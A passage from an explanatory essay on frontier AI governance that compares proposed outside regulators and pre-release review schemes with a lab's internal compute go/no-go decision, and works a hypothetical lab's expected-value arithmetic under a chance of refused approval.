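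American proposals in 2026 borrowed from other industries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a body like FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that government agencies define hazard levels, as they do for nuclear sites, and place independent examiners inside AI companies. In July, the White House was close to completing a framework for voluntary review of frontier models before release. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted doubts about which models it covered and whether it was really voluntary.

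These schemes are meant to protect the public, while the go/no-go sheet protects the lab's compute. A safety regulator could properly approve a harmless model that wasted $300 million, and a compute reviewer could approve a profitable model that was dangerous. The two gates also belong at different times. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that labs wait at least 10 days before using a new model internally for anything except safety tests. The proposal would let training continue during the wait, partly because banning it would encourage labs to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

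Some safety rules do stop training, however. Under the policy in OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, the company could not continue developing a model if its risk rating after safeguards was "critical", the level above "high".

Outside approval would also change the lab's calculation. If the invented lab's finished model had a 10% chance of being refused approval and earning nothing, the average value of a success would fall from $500 million to $450 million. The chance of success needed to break even would rise from 55% to just under 62%, and a second rehearsal of the smaller recipe would no longer be worth its cost.
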